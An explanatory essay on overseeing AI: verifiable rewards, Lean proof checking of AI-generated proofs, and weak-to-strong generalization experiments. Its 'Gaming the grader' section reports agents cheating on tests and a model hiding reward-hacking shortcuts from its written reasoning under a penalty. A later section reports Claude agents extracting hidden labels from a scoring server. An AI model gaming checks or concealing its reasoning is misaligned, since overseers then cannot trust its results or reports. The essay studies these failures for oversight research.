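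Go may also be a misleading guide to how common hidden weaknesses are in other systems. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs might be unusually vulnerable, but Tseng and colleagues regard Go as a favorable case for a defender, because the programs are far stronger than people and an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves. A serious error in Go also eventually affects the score, whereas an AI investment adviser trained in a simulated market could misjudge a rare kind of crash for years before one occurred and revealed the error.

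## What changes when a program grades the answers?

In mathematics and programming, an *automatic grader*, a program that scores answers without human judgment, can take the place of a game's rules. It may compare a number with an answer key, run code on a set of tests, or check every step of a proof. Researchers call training on these scores *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*. People still choose the problems and write the grader, but tests and proof checkers can also score answers that no person could have produced.

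### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

The Chinese company DeepSeek described a well-known example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It started with a *base model*, a language model that had learned to predict text but had no training as an assistant. DeepSeek then trained it on problems in mathematics, coding and logic, without showing it any worked solutions. The model had to write its reasoning between two tags and put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, where a simple program could find it. Its reward was

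reward = accuracy reward + format reward

The accuracy reward depended on whether the answer was correct, and the format reward on whether the model used the tags. Neither depended on whether the reasoning made sense, so a bad argument that reached the right number earned the full reward. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for these tasks because it had found that a learner tends to exploit such models' errors during large-scale training.

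The training method, called GRPO, has the model answer each question several times and compares the answers with one another. If answer i earns reward rᵢ, its *advantage* is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward) / (standard deviation of the rewards)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If two of eight answers are right and earn 1 each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong, they all earn the same reward, so the model learns nothing from the question.

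On AIME, a contest for strong American high-school students, the model's accuracy rose from about 16% to more than 70%, and its answers grew longer. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how the model began to reconsider what it had written, often after a phrase such as "wait". DeepSeek had not given it examples of this habit. Reconsidering presumably led to more correct answers, so the reward made it more common.

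The model's reasoning was hard for people to use, and DeepSeek called its output "often not suitable for reading" (quoted in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, 2026). To make the output of its next model, DeepSeek-R1, readable, the company added a small amount of human-designed data before the reinforcement learning. The data also improved performance. Human examples helped here, whereas in Go a self-taught network overtook one trained on human games.

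### Models that set their own problems

People have to collect problems for this kind of training, and a strong learner may run out of useful ones. *Absolute Zero* (2025) has one model both write the problems and solve them. Each problem involves a short program, an input and an output. If the program doubles a number and adds one, the input 3 gives the output 7. The model can then practice three tasks:

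- **Deduction:** predict the output from the program and the input.
- **Abduction:** find an input that gives the output.
- **Induction:** write a program that fits several pairs of inputs and outputs.

A computer runs each proposed program to confirm that it works, is safe to run and gives the same output every time. Running the program also produces the correct answer, so nobody has to supply one. The model gets a larger reward for proposing problems that are hard but possible. If it solves a problem in a share s of its attempts, the reward is 1 − s, except that problems it always or never solves get no reward. For example, the reward for a problem it solves in two of eight attempts is 0.75.

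As in self-play, the model can keep its blind spots, because it never practices the kinds of problem that it doesn't think of proposing.

### New abilities or better aim?

DeepSeek-R1-Zero may have improved because training taught it to solve new kinds of problem, or because training made it reliably give answers it could already reach with luck. Researchers call the second possibility *sharpening*.

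Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to separate the two with a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The table shows an invented example with 100 problems.

| Model | Chance of success per attempt | pass@1 | pass@100 |
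|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5% on every problem | 5% | 99% |
| Trained model | 100% on 70 problems, 0% on 30 | 70% | 70% |

The trained model is much more useful to someone who wants one answer, but the base model can solve more of the problems if it gets enough attempts. Yue and colleagues found this in several families of models on mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. The trained models solved more problems when given a few attempts at each, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. The base models could already produce the reasoning that the trained models used. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training had not taken the models beyond what their base models could do, whereas training a model on a stronger model's answers could add new ways of reasoning.

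Experiments with deliberately bad rewards also suggest sharpening. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025) cites research in which random or incorrect rewards could replace correct ones for some models, such as Qwen2.5-Math, but not all. A random reward carries no information about mathematics, so any skill that appears must come from what the model had already learned.

Pass@k gives credit for lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. A base model's high score at large k may therefore overstate what it can work out.

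Other researchers found gains beyond the base model. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for much longer and on more varied tasks. It beat its base model across a wide range of k and solved some problems that the base model did not solve in any number of attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum, in which the problems come in a planned order, can also get past the base model's limits.

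Both sides may be describing the same process at different stages. A model that gets each step of a 20-step proof right half the time will complete the proof about once in a million attempts. If practice on shorter proofs raises its success at each step to 95%, it will complete the long one 36% of the time. In one sense the training only sharpened the model's abilities, since the base model could already do every step, but in practice the base model could not have produced the whole proof.

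AI systems also produced proofs in 2026 that no person had found, so they could not have copied these from existing text. This doesn't settle how much reinforcement learning contributed, because the systems had other help. OpenAI put thousands of agents on a problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow (Conover, *AI may have solved one of math's biggest puzzles, raising controversy*, 2026). Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) reported about 10,000 agents working for 88 hours. With so many attempts and a way to check them, even a model that rarely succeeds can find a proof. The proof in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) took months of expert guidance from a mathematician.

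### What a proof checker guarantees

These proofs are very hard to oversee because few people could judge them by reading. Many came with a *formal proof*, which Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, defines as a proof checked exhaustively down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic. Mathematicians usually write such proofs in a programming language and have a computer check them. The most popular system is Lean, whose shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems.

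Until recently, writing formal proofs took too much labor for most research. Hales cites the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to stack spheres. Its formal proof took about 20 years of human work. In September 2026, Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that its AI had written in 11 days.

If Lean accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, provided the checking software works properly. The overseer doesn't have to understand the steps, and it doesn't matter who wrote the proof or why.

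The largest test came on November 20, 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released an AI-generated proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which is about how evenly the prime numbers are spread. A simple formula predicts about 78,630 primes below one million, and there are 78,498. The error of about 130 is well under 1,000, the square root of a million. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the hypothesis implies the error never grows much faster than the square root.

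The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line per second, day and night, would take more than six months. Alpöge released no version for human readers, because the written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Yet within about a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct, after checks that covered four ways it could have failed.

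| What could go wrong | How people checked |
|---|---|
| The formal statement doesn't express the Riemann hypothesis | The statement was already in Mathlib, and experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it |
| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it and obtained the same exported proof |
| The code proves a different theorem | Two independent tools compared the theorem with Mathlib's statement and found an exact match |
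| A bug in Lean lets a false proof through | Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the exported proof |

The last check mattered because Lean has had bugs. Aaronson notes that some allowed proofs that 0 = 1, and argues that a sufficiently motivated AI could almost certainly exploit such flaws. Checkers written by different people are unlikely to share a bug. Two of the checkers also come with formal proofs, relative to set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. The checkers worked from an exported list of the proof's steps, so harmful code in the original files could not interfere with them.

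### Proving the wrong statement

A checker can't tell whether a formal statement means what its author intended. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives a small example in Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem concerns positive whole numbers, and someone might write it in Lean as:

for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, if n ≥ 3, then aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ

This looks right, but Lean counts zero as a natural number. Because 0³ + 0³ = 0³, the statement is false.

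People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If the author excluded zero but wrote n = 3 instead of n ≥ 3, the statement would be true and Lean would accept a correct proof of it. But the proof would cover only one case, which mathematicians settled in the 18th century.

Lean files can also prove less than a reader assumes. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematical papers, and 290 of their theorems came with Lean code. Buzzard reports that in about 38 cases the code did not state the paper's main theorem. For example, one paper proved Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its Lean file covered only a lesser result from the same paper. OpenAI had not claimed otherwise, but someone who saw only that the paper came with Lean code could have assumed that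 Lean had checked the proof of the conjecture.

Checking a statement takes longer when Mathlib lacks the necessary definitions. Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem with one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's formal statement depends on about 5,600 lines of AI-written definitions, and Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have checked the most intricate of them carefully. He thinks the strongest evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's system proved it, since a wrong definition might well have made the theorem false.

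A formal proof also doesn't confirm the written argument that comes with it. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave a chatbot a bad argument for a true claim, that

x³ − x² − x + 1 ≥ 0 whenever x ≥ −1

The argument factored the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)². At x = 0 those factors give −1, but the expression equals 1. When the researchers asked the chatbot to turn this argument into Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a proof that Lean accepted. A user who took this as a check of the original argument would have missed the mistake.

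Bastounis and colleagues found differences of this kind between OpenAI's Navier–Stokes paper and its Lean proof. One estimate in the paper needs information about four extra derivatives of one function to control another, while the Lean version needs five. They say that the Lean proof establishes the theorem, but that someone still has to check the paper's own reasoning. They don't claim that the paper is wrong.

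Even a faithful formal statement can miss what people wanted. The official Navier–Stokes problem asks whether the equations can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed. Its wording allows an outside force, and OpenAI's proof of September 2026 used one tailored to cause a blowup. The proof met the official conditions, so a checker would have accepted it. But most experts had wanted to know whether a fluid could blow up without such a force, as Howlett explains in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* Three mathematicians soon proved that OpenAI's method cannot answer that question. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster, with heavy help from AI, proved that a blowup can also happen without an outside force.

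### What a proof teaches

Mathematicians also want proofs to explain why a theorem is true and suggest ideas for further research. Five days before OpenAI announced its proof, the mathematician Terence Tao used Navier–Stokes to illustrate what could be lost if AI solved a problem. As Tao (2026) pointed out, engineers already simulate fluids well, and an answer would not greatly change weather forecasting. Much of the problem's value lay in the progress that might come from solving it. A solution generated mainly by AI could settle the question and leave it useless as a source of further advances.

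Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three proofs from November by how well people had understood them. A proof about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, had a readable paper. The new Navier–Stokes proof had a clear general strategy, but its paper needed more work. The Riemann proof existed only in Lean, and Aaronson expects mathematicians to need years to explain its ideas in their own terms.

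A written paper may not help much either. OpenAI's October release included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the limits of fast approximate solutions to many optimization problems. Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the proof came with a Lean certificate.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked towards such a proof for many years, compared the paper to "something written by someone who's on psychedelics". She couldn't read it without help from AI, and she thought many of its citations were irrelevant. But she also found a completely new construction in it and expected to learn a lot from it. A day after the release, apparently nobody had understood the proof.

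People can sometimes do this work quickly. In October 2026, an internal Anthropic model produced faster methods for two standard computing problems. One, called 3SUM, is to determine whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do. The other is to find the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook methods take about n² and n³ steps for n numbers or points. Researchers widely believed that no method could do substantially better, as Computational Complexity's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026) describes. The new methods take about n^1.9992 and n^2.9995 steps. For a list of a million numbers, n^1.9992 is only about 1% less than n², but the lower exponents prove the common belief false.

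Alman and Vassilevska Williams (2026), in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, turned the model's proof into one that other researchers could follow. They replaced needless inventions with citations of known results, removed unnecessary algebra and added missing references. They also strengthened the result by removing the method's reliance on random choices. Both were experts in the area, and Vassilevska Williams and a student had already tried the model's approach with different ingredients. A proof built on unfamiliar ideas would be harder to simplify.

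### Gaming the grader

A set of tests, like a learned reward, can have gaps that a learner exploits. Suppose a programmer wants a function that returns the larger of two numbers, and tests it on the pairs (2, 5) and (1, 9). A function that always returns the second number passes both tests. The pair (8, 3) would expose this shortcut, but only if someone thinks to include it.

Proof checkers are much harder to fool, but they also need safeguards. In Lean, an author can use the keyword "sorry" to leave a gap in a proof, or add new axioms. Either could make an unproved theorem look finished, so a careful check forbids both. An AI could also change a definition to make the theorem trivial, so the people who checked the Riemann proof compared its statement with Mathlib's.

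AI agents vary widely in how often they cheat. Gray Swan, a security company, tested agents in 25 scenarios for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The range suggests that developers can greatly reduce cheating, although the scores alone don't show what worked. Even the lowest rate would mean about 80 cases in 10,000 runs if ordinary tasks resembled the tests. The rates also exclude any cheating the testers missed.

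Developers can look for shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, where it may describe what it is about to do. Penalizing those descriptions can make them less useful. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), Google described a training run that accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

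The model could avoid the penalty by giving up a shortcut or by leaving it out of its reasoning, and the training rewarded both. Someone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have seen a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. Reasoning can still be incomplete without a penalty, since the model already didn't mention 11.2% of its shortcuts before the penalty was added.

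### How far the grade can be trusted

With a proof checker, an overseer can confirm a result far beyond human skill, as the Lean community did with the Riemann hypothesis. Other graders offer weaker assurance. An answer key works only if someone already has the answers, and tests cover only the cases someone included. With any of these graders, a person still has to decide whether it measures what people wanted. The official Navier–Stokes problem shows that even experts can leave a gap in a question they have studied for decades.

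A passing grade doesn't show the overseer the reasoning behind an answer. DeepSeek's reward didn't require the reasoning to be readable, and Lean will accept a proof that nobody understands. People can work out the reasons afterwards, but experts may need weeks for one result and years for another.

Whether an overseer notices a failure depends on where it occurs. A false step in a formal proof would have to get past several independent checkers, but an error in the definitions or the tests can pass unnoticed because the grader gives full marks to an answer that shares it. A payroll program could pass a thousand tests and still underpay everyone hired on February 29 if none of the tests used that date.

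## How can a strong model learn more than its weaker supervisor knows?

Most tasks have no equivalent of a proof checker, so people have to supply the labels, even if the model they are training is already more capable than they are. Researchers study this by using a small model in place of the person. The small model labels some examples, and a larger model learns from those labels and sometimes becomes more accurate than its supervisor. This result is called *weak-to-strong generalization*.

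### The three-step experiment

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2024), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, introduced the standard experiment at OpenAI. It has three steps:

1. Train a small language model on a task with correct labels. This is the weak supervisor.
2. Have the supervisor label new examples, and train a large model on those labels, mistakes included. This is the strong student.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels. Its score is the student's ceiling.

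The *performance gap recovered*, or PGR, is the share of the distance between supervisor and ceiling that the student covers:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student 78 and the ceiling is 90, the PGR is 18/30, or 0.6. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0, one that reaches the ceiling has a PGR of 1, and one that scores 54 has a PGR of −0.2.

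The researchers used models from the GPT-4 family, the largest of which was trained with about ten million times as much computing power as the smallest. They published the first results in December 2023, so the models are now old, but the pattern still guides research.

| Task | PGR from plain training on weak labels | What raised it |
|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | Rewarding the student's confidence |
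| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, up to 40% or more when the two models were close in size | Training models of intermediate size in turn, each on the previous one's labels |
| Predicting which chatbot answers people prefer | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student on the conversations without their ratings |

On the language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when its labels came from a model at the level of GPT-2, which was released in 2019. Larger students recovered more of the gap on language tasks but less on chess puzzles. The third task is closest to how developers train assistants, because it is what a reward model does. Results on that task were poor, and Burns and colleagues concluded that training on human feedback might work badly for models much more capable than people.

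The method that rewards confidence is called the *confidence loss*. It replaces the supervisor's label with a blend:

target = (1 − α) × (supervisor's probability) + α × (student's own answer, rounded to 0 or 1)

Suppose the supervisor gives a statement a 30% chance of being true, while the student rates it more likely true than false. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.65, so training pushes the student towards "true" even though the supervisor rates "false" more likely. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this method raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. With a GPT-2-level supervisor, GPT-4 performed almost as well as GPT-3.5, the model between GPT-3 and GPT-4. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023), a summary for general readers, places the result between GPT-3 and GPT-3.5.

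### Drawing out what the model already knows

The usual explanation is that the large model already has the skill from *pretraining*, its earlier training on general text, and the labels only have to indicate the task. The same explanation applied to the French speaker with the badly written script.

Burns and colleagues found some direct evidence for this inside the student. They trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from a model's internal activity. The classifier was right 72% of the time on the pretrained model and 78% of the time after the model had trained on weak labels, so training on flawed labels had made the right answers easier to find. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82% accuracy.

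But the student also copied some mistakes. It agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right, which could not happen if it had learned only the supervisor's correct answers. Students sometimes began to fit the supervisor's errors before finishing one pass through the training examples. Stopping training at the best moment would have improved them significantly, but finding that moment required correct labels.

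The student may also gain some new knowledge. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, trained 12 pairs of models on 15 datasets. Students gained more on tasks where they and their supervisors made different mistakes. The researchers think each model knew things the other didn't, and that better methods could therefore take a student further than the usual ceiling suggests. They also found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, which would leave less to gain from such differences.

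### Errors the student cannot copy

A student improves on its supervisor when it learns the correct part of the labels but fails to learn the mistakes. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, expressed this as a formula:

student's error ≤ supervisor's error − misfit

Each error is an average squared difference from the truth. The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's answers and the supervisor's labels.

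Suppose two identical parcels weigh 10 kg each, and a supervisor labels them 8 kg and 14 kg. The student already knows that identical parcels weigh the same, so it gives both the number that best fits the labels, which is 11. The supervisor's mean squared error is (2² + 4²)/2 = 10. The misfit, which is the mean squared gap between the student's answers and the labels, is (3² + 3²)/2 = 9. The student's own error is 1² = 1, which equals the supervisor's error minus the misfit. Knowing that the parcels weigh the same let the student remove nine-tenths of the supervisor's error without ever seeing a correct label.

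The proof uses Pythagoras's theorem. We can picture all the sets of answers the student could give as a flat surface, with the supervisor's labels at a point above it. Training moves the student to the point on the surface nearest the labels, which is directly below them. If the truth also lies on the surface, the labels, the student and the truth form a right-angled triangle, and the supervisor's error is the square of the longest side.

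This requires that the student can represent the truth, that it finds the best fit to the labels, and that it can learn any blend of two functions it can learn separately. The last condition holds when training adjusts only the final layer of a network. Charikar and colleagues also proved a version with extra error terms for a student that can only approximate the truth and sees a limited number of labels. In their experiments, the gain closely matched the misfit.

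The first condition matters most. If the parcels are not identical and really do weigh 8 kg and 14 kg, the labels are perfect, but the student still answers 11 for both. The misfit is still 9, and this time it is all damage. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact equation that covers both cases when the student picks the closest fit from a fixed linear set of functions:

gain = (the part of the supervisor's error that the student cannot represent) − (the student's error when trained on correct labels)

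In the first case the gain is 9 − 0 = 9, and in the second it is 0 − 9 = −9. The labels and the student's answers are the same in both cases.

Li and Cai also show that the most accurate supervisor may not be the best teacher, because the student may inherit more of that supervisor's error. Suppose a second supervisor labels the two identical 10 kg parcels as 12 kg each. Its error is 4, compared with 10 for the first supervisor. But the student knows nothing that rules out two 12 kg parcels, so it copies the mistake in full and has an error of 4, compared with 1 when it learns from the first supervisor.

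*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (2025) extends the formula to other ways of measuring error, including those commonly used to train classifiers. According to the paper, the gain may still be small for a given supervisor, and lower error by these measures doesn't guarantee more correct answers.

### Does the student have to be stronger?

In the parcel example, the student improved because its possible answers were restricted. With greater capacity, it could have learned "8 and 14" exactly, leaving a misfit of zero and no gain. So the "strong" in weak-to-strong needs explaining.

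Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested a student with no advantage over its teacher. Both were linear models of the same size, fitted by the same rule and trained to completion. The student still outperformed its teacher when the number of teacher-labeled examples was in an intermediate range. With too few examples, the student learned too little of the task, and with too many, it inherited the teacher's noise. When the student had more capacity than the teacher, an intermediate number of labels was still necessary in some conditions. In others, more labels helped as long as the student was large enough.

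In *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Moniri and Hassani (2025) analyse other sources of improvement. One is *regularization*, a penalty during training that discourages a model from fitting every detail of its data. A teacher trained with too small a penalty learns some noise, and a student trained with a larger one can leave that noise out. In another, which is closer to the usual explanation, the student learns the easy features of a task from its teacher and relies on its own pretraining for features the teacher cannot capture.

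Stopping training early can also help. In the small image networks studied in *From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025), the student corrected many of the teacher's wrong labels early in training, but its error returned to about the teacher's when it was trained until it fitted every label. *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) reports a similar limit for language models. Students larger than their teachers outperformed them only when teacher-labeled text was limited, and matched them when there was enough of it.

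A simple calculation suggests why more labels can hurt. The research group EleutherAI compares the student's pretraining to a prior belief that favors the truth, while the labels are better evidence for the supervisor's own habits. Suppose the odds start at 1,000 to 1 that the labels mark what is true, rather than what the supervisor believes. The supervisor is right 90% of the time, and a perfect model of its beliefs would predict every label. After 20 labels, two of them wrong, the odds have fallen to

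1,000 × 0.9¹⁸ × 0.1² ≈ 1.5 to 1

After 40 labels with the same share of mistakes, the odds are about 440 to 1 in favor of copying the supervisor. Networks don't calculate odds like this, and a supervisor's beliefs are usually too complicated to learn from 40 examples. But a student with enough capacity and enough labels can learn them, and training rewards it for doing so.

The student therefore doesn't have to be the stronger model to outperform its teacher. It has to learn what is correct in the teacher's labels more easily than it learns the mistakes, and a shortage of labels, a penalty, early stopping or prior knowledge can make that happen. Prior knowledge matters most for overseers of advanced AI, because the other three mainly remove the teacher's noise and can't supply facts the teacher never had.

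### Replications and failures

EleutherAI repeated the experiment with public models, using one with half a billion parameters to supervise one with eight billion. The student beat its supervisor on all 21 datasets that could show a difference; on four others, every model was already almost perfect. The confidence loss did better than ordinary training on 16 of the 21, which is only weak evidence that it helps. Burns and colleagues had also seen little effect from it on models of about this size. Having the student relabel its training examples and start again did not consistently help, and neither did several attempts to remove or correct bad labels.

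Results can differ greatly between tasks that look alike. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026) used GPT-2 to supervise a 14-billion-parameter model on three sets of questions.

| Questions | Supervisor | Student | Student with confidence loss | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science (SciQ) | 64.7% | 77.9% | 82.2% | 93.4% |
| Reading (BoolQ) | 64.9% | 65.9% | 62.2% | 89.9% |
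| Everyday reasoning (CosmosQA) | 67.2% | 72.0% | 73.4% | 89.7% |

The three supervisors were about equally accurate, but the PGR from plain training was 46% for science, 4% for reading and 21% for everyday reasoning. The confidence loss helped most in science but pushed the student below its supervisor in reading. It reinforces the answers the student already favours, so it can lower accuracy where those answers are often wrong. With a better supervisor, it helped in reading too.

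Unfamiliar material causes more serious failures. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a radiologist who has to label scans from a different machine. To imitate this, the researchers trained a weak image classifier on clear photographs and had it label photographs with 19 kinds of corruption. For 11 of the 19 kinds, the student trained on those labels was less accurate than its supervisor.

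Their remedy, RAVEN, uses several weak supervisors. The student starts with images they all agree on, then learns how much weight to give each supervisor. It usually gave the most weight to the best supervisor without seeing any correct labels, and it beat the other methods by more than 30% on unfamiliar data. Like other ways of pooling teachers, RAVEN depends on the supervisors making different mistakes.

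Some recent methods also improve the student at tasks the weak model did not teach. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a student trained on mathematics with a small expert model improved from 38.9 to 56.5 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, surpassing the small expert's 51.8. A simpler version of the method reached 54.4 but slightly lowered the student's score on an instruction-following test.

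### Choosing which labels to trust

Another approach is to discard labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) trained a small network to estimate from the supervisor's internal activity whether each of its answers was correct. A model's internal activity may contain signs of an error that its answer doesn't show. The student then trained only on the labels this network rated most likely to be correct. On multiple-choice questions about general knowledge, 98% of the labels kept were correct.

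| General-knowledge questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervisor (1 billion parameters) | 43.1% |
| Student (13 billion parameters) before training | 73.8% |
| Student trained on randomly chosen weak labels | 74.7% |
| Student trained on trusted weak labels | 80.9% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 81.2% |

Filtering worked nearly as well as correct labels here. In five of eight combinations of models, the difference was too small to detect. Filtering was better in one, and correct labels were better in two.

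These numbers also show that a high PGR doesn't establish that the weak labels improved the student much. The student was far more accurate than its supervisor before it had any labels, so it would have had a PGR of 0.81 without learning anything. Random weak labels raise that to only 0.83. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure progress from the untrained student's score, which gives 12% for random labels and 96% for trusted ones.

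The filter needs some correct labels for training, but they can come from a different set of questions. It worked when the researchers trained it on one multiple-choice test and used it on another, or trained it on easier mathematics problems and used it on harder ones. It became less reliable when the format changed, for example from multiple-choice questions to chess puzzles. Lang and colleagues' method also needs other questions with known answers, which it uses to train the student to predict whether it can answer a question correctly. The method then uses weak labels only for questions the student probably can't answer. This raised the PGR in all three rows of the earlier table, to 65%, 15% and 35%.

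### Nine Claude agents and a PGR of 0.97

PGR is a single number that a computer can calculate, so AI agents can also try to improve it. Anthropic tested this in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026), using a supervisor with half a billion parameters and a student with four billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people had preferred, the kind of task on which Burns and colleagues had their worst results.

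Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for a combined 800 hours over five days. Each had its own workspace, and they shared findings on a forum. They could send predictions as often as they liked to a server, which returned a PGR score but not the correct labels. Their best method reached 0.97, and the whole effort cost about $18,000.

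The agents made less progress when they all began with the same instructions, because they soon settled on similar ideas. Giving each a different but vague starting point worked much better. Requiring a fixed sequence of research steps made them perform worse, because it kept them from running a quick test of an idea before committing to it.

Most of their methods gave more weight to the student's own knowledge. One, with a PGR of 0.78, treats the weak label as an unreliable witness. Suppose the student's own view gives answer B an 80% chance of being the better one, but the supervisor chooses A and is right only 60% of the time on examples like this. The chance that B is better is then

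(0.8 × 0.4) / (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6) ≈ 73%

and the student trains on that figure. The method estimates the supervisor's reliability from features such as how confident it was and whether the student agreed. Another method, which reached 0.93, rewarded the student for giving confident answers that stayed the same when the two options changed places.

The researchers then tried two of the methods on tasks the agents had not worked on. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), the best method reached a PGR of 0.94 in mathematics and 0.47 in coding, which was still twice the human result. The second-best reached 0.75 in mathematics but made the student worse at coding, where the student's own first guesses were much poorer.

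A test at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4, produced a gain of half a point, too small to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect that they elicited Sonnet's own opinions poorly, because they asked it only for a one-word choice between the answers. Anthropic's summary describes this as a test of the agents' most effective method, but the technical report identifies it as the "unreliable witness" method, which had a PGR of 0.78. So one method failed to transfer, and the most effective one may not have been tried at that scale.

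Some agents gamed the setup. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, ignoring the supervisor. In coding, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Others found correct labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had predicted none of these tricks, and they disqualified the entries they caught. Limiting the number of submissions stopped the cheating only when the limit was very strict.

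The comparison of 0.23 with 0.97 somewhat overstates the agents' advantage. The people were tuning existing methods, and two people could not have worked 800 hours in a week. The agents could also score their methods on the test questions as often as they liked, so they could have fitted their methods to those questions. The results in mathematics and coding are better evidence, because there the researchers allowed only changes of settings. But the server calculated every score from correct labels. Someone supervising a model on questions that nobody can answer would have no correct labels, and so could not use scores to pick the best of the agents' ideas.

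In a follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents work on ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and flattery, that public tests can measure. The agents' best methods significantly reduced all ten. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* argues that handing safety research to agents in this way could still make people believe that a dangerous system is safe, even if no agent is trying to deceive them.

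### Are small models like human overseers?

The experiments are useful only if a small model supervising a large one resembles a person supervising a more capable AI. One difference is that language models have had a lot of practice predicting what people write, mistakes included, but no comparable practice predicting a small model's mistakes. Burns and colleagues say that a highly capable model might therefore just reproduce human judgments, and that today's experiments may make the problem look easier than it will be.

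In partial reply, the researchers found that larger students agreed with their supervisors less, although their greater capacity should have made copying easier. This is reassuring about small models' errors but is little evidence about human ones. In an appendix to the first version, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), they compared random errors with errors that the student could easily reproduce, and concluded that the pattern of mistakes matters as well as their number. The misfit formula likewise implies that a student that can copy every human error may gain nothing. A better test, which the researchers suggest as future work, would have people label questions outside their expertise.

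The answers may also have been in the student's pretraining data. Simple science questions like those in SciQ probably appear on many websites, so the labels only had to bring out what the student had already learned. A future model's most advanced skills might come from trial and error, with no human text that describes them. Burns and colleagues avoided this problem in one test by using AlexNet, an older image classifier, to supervise models that had learned from pictures without labels. The PGR was still between about 40% and 60%. A student can therefore outperform its supervisor without having seen written answers, though recognizing objects in photographs is very different from judging a plan that no person understands.

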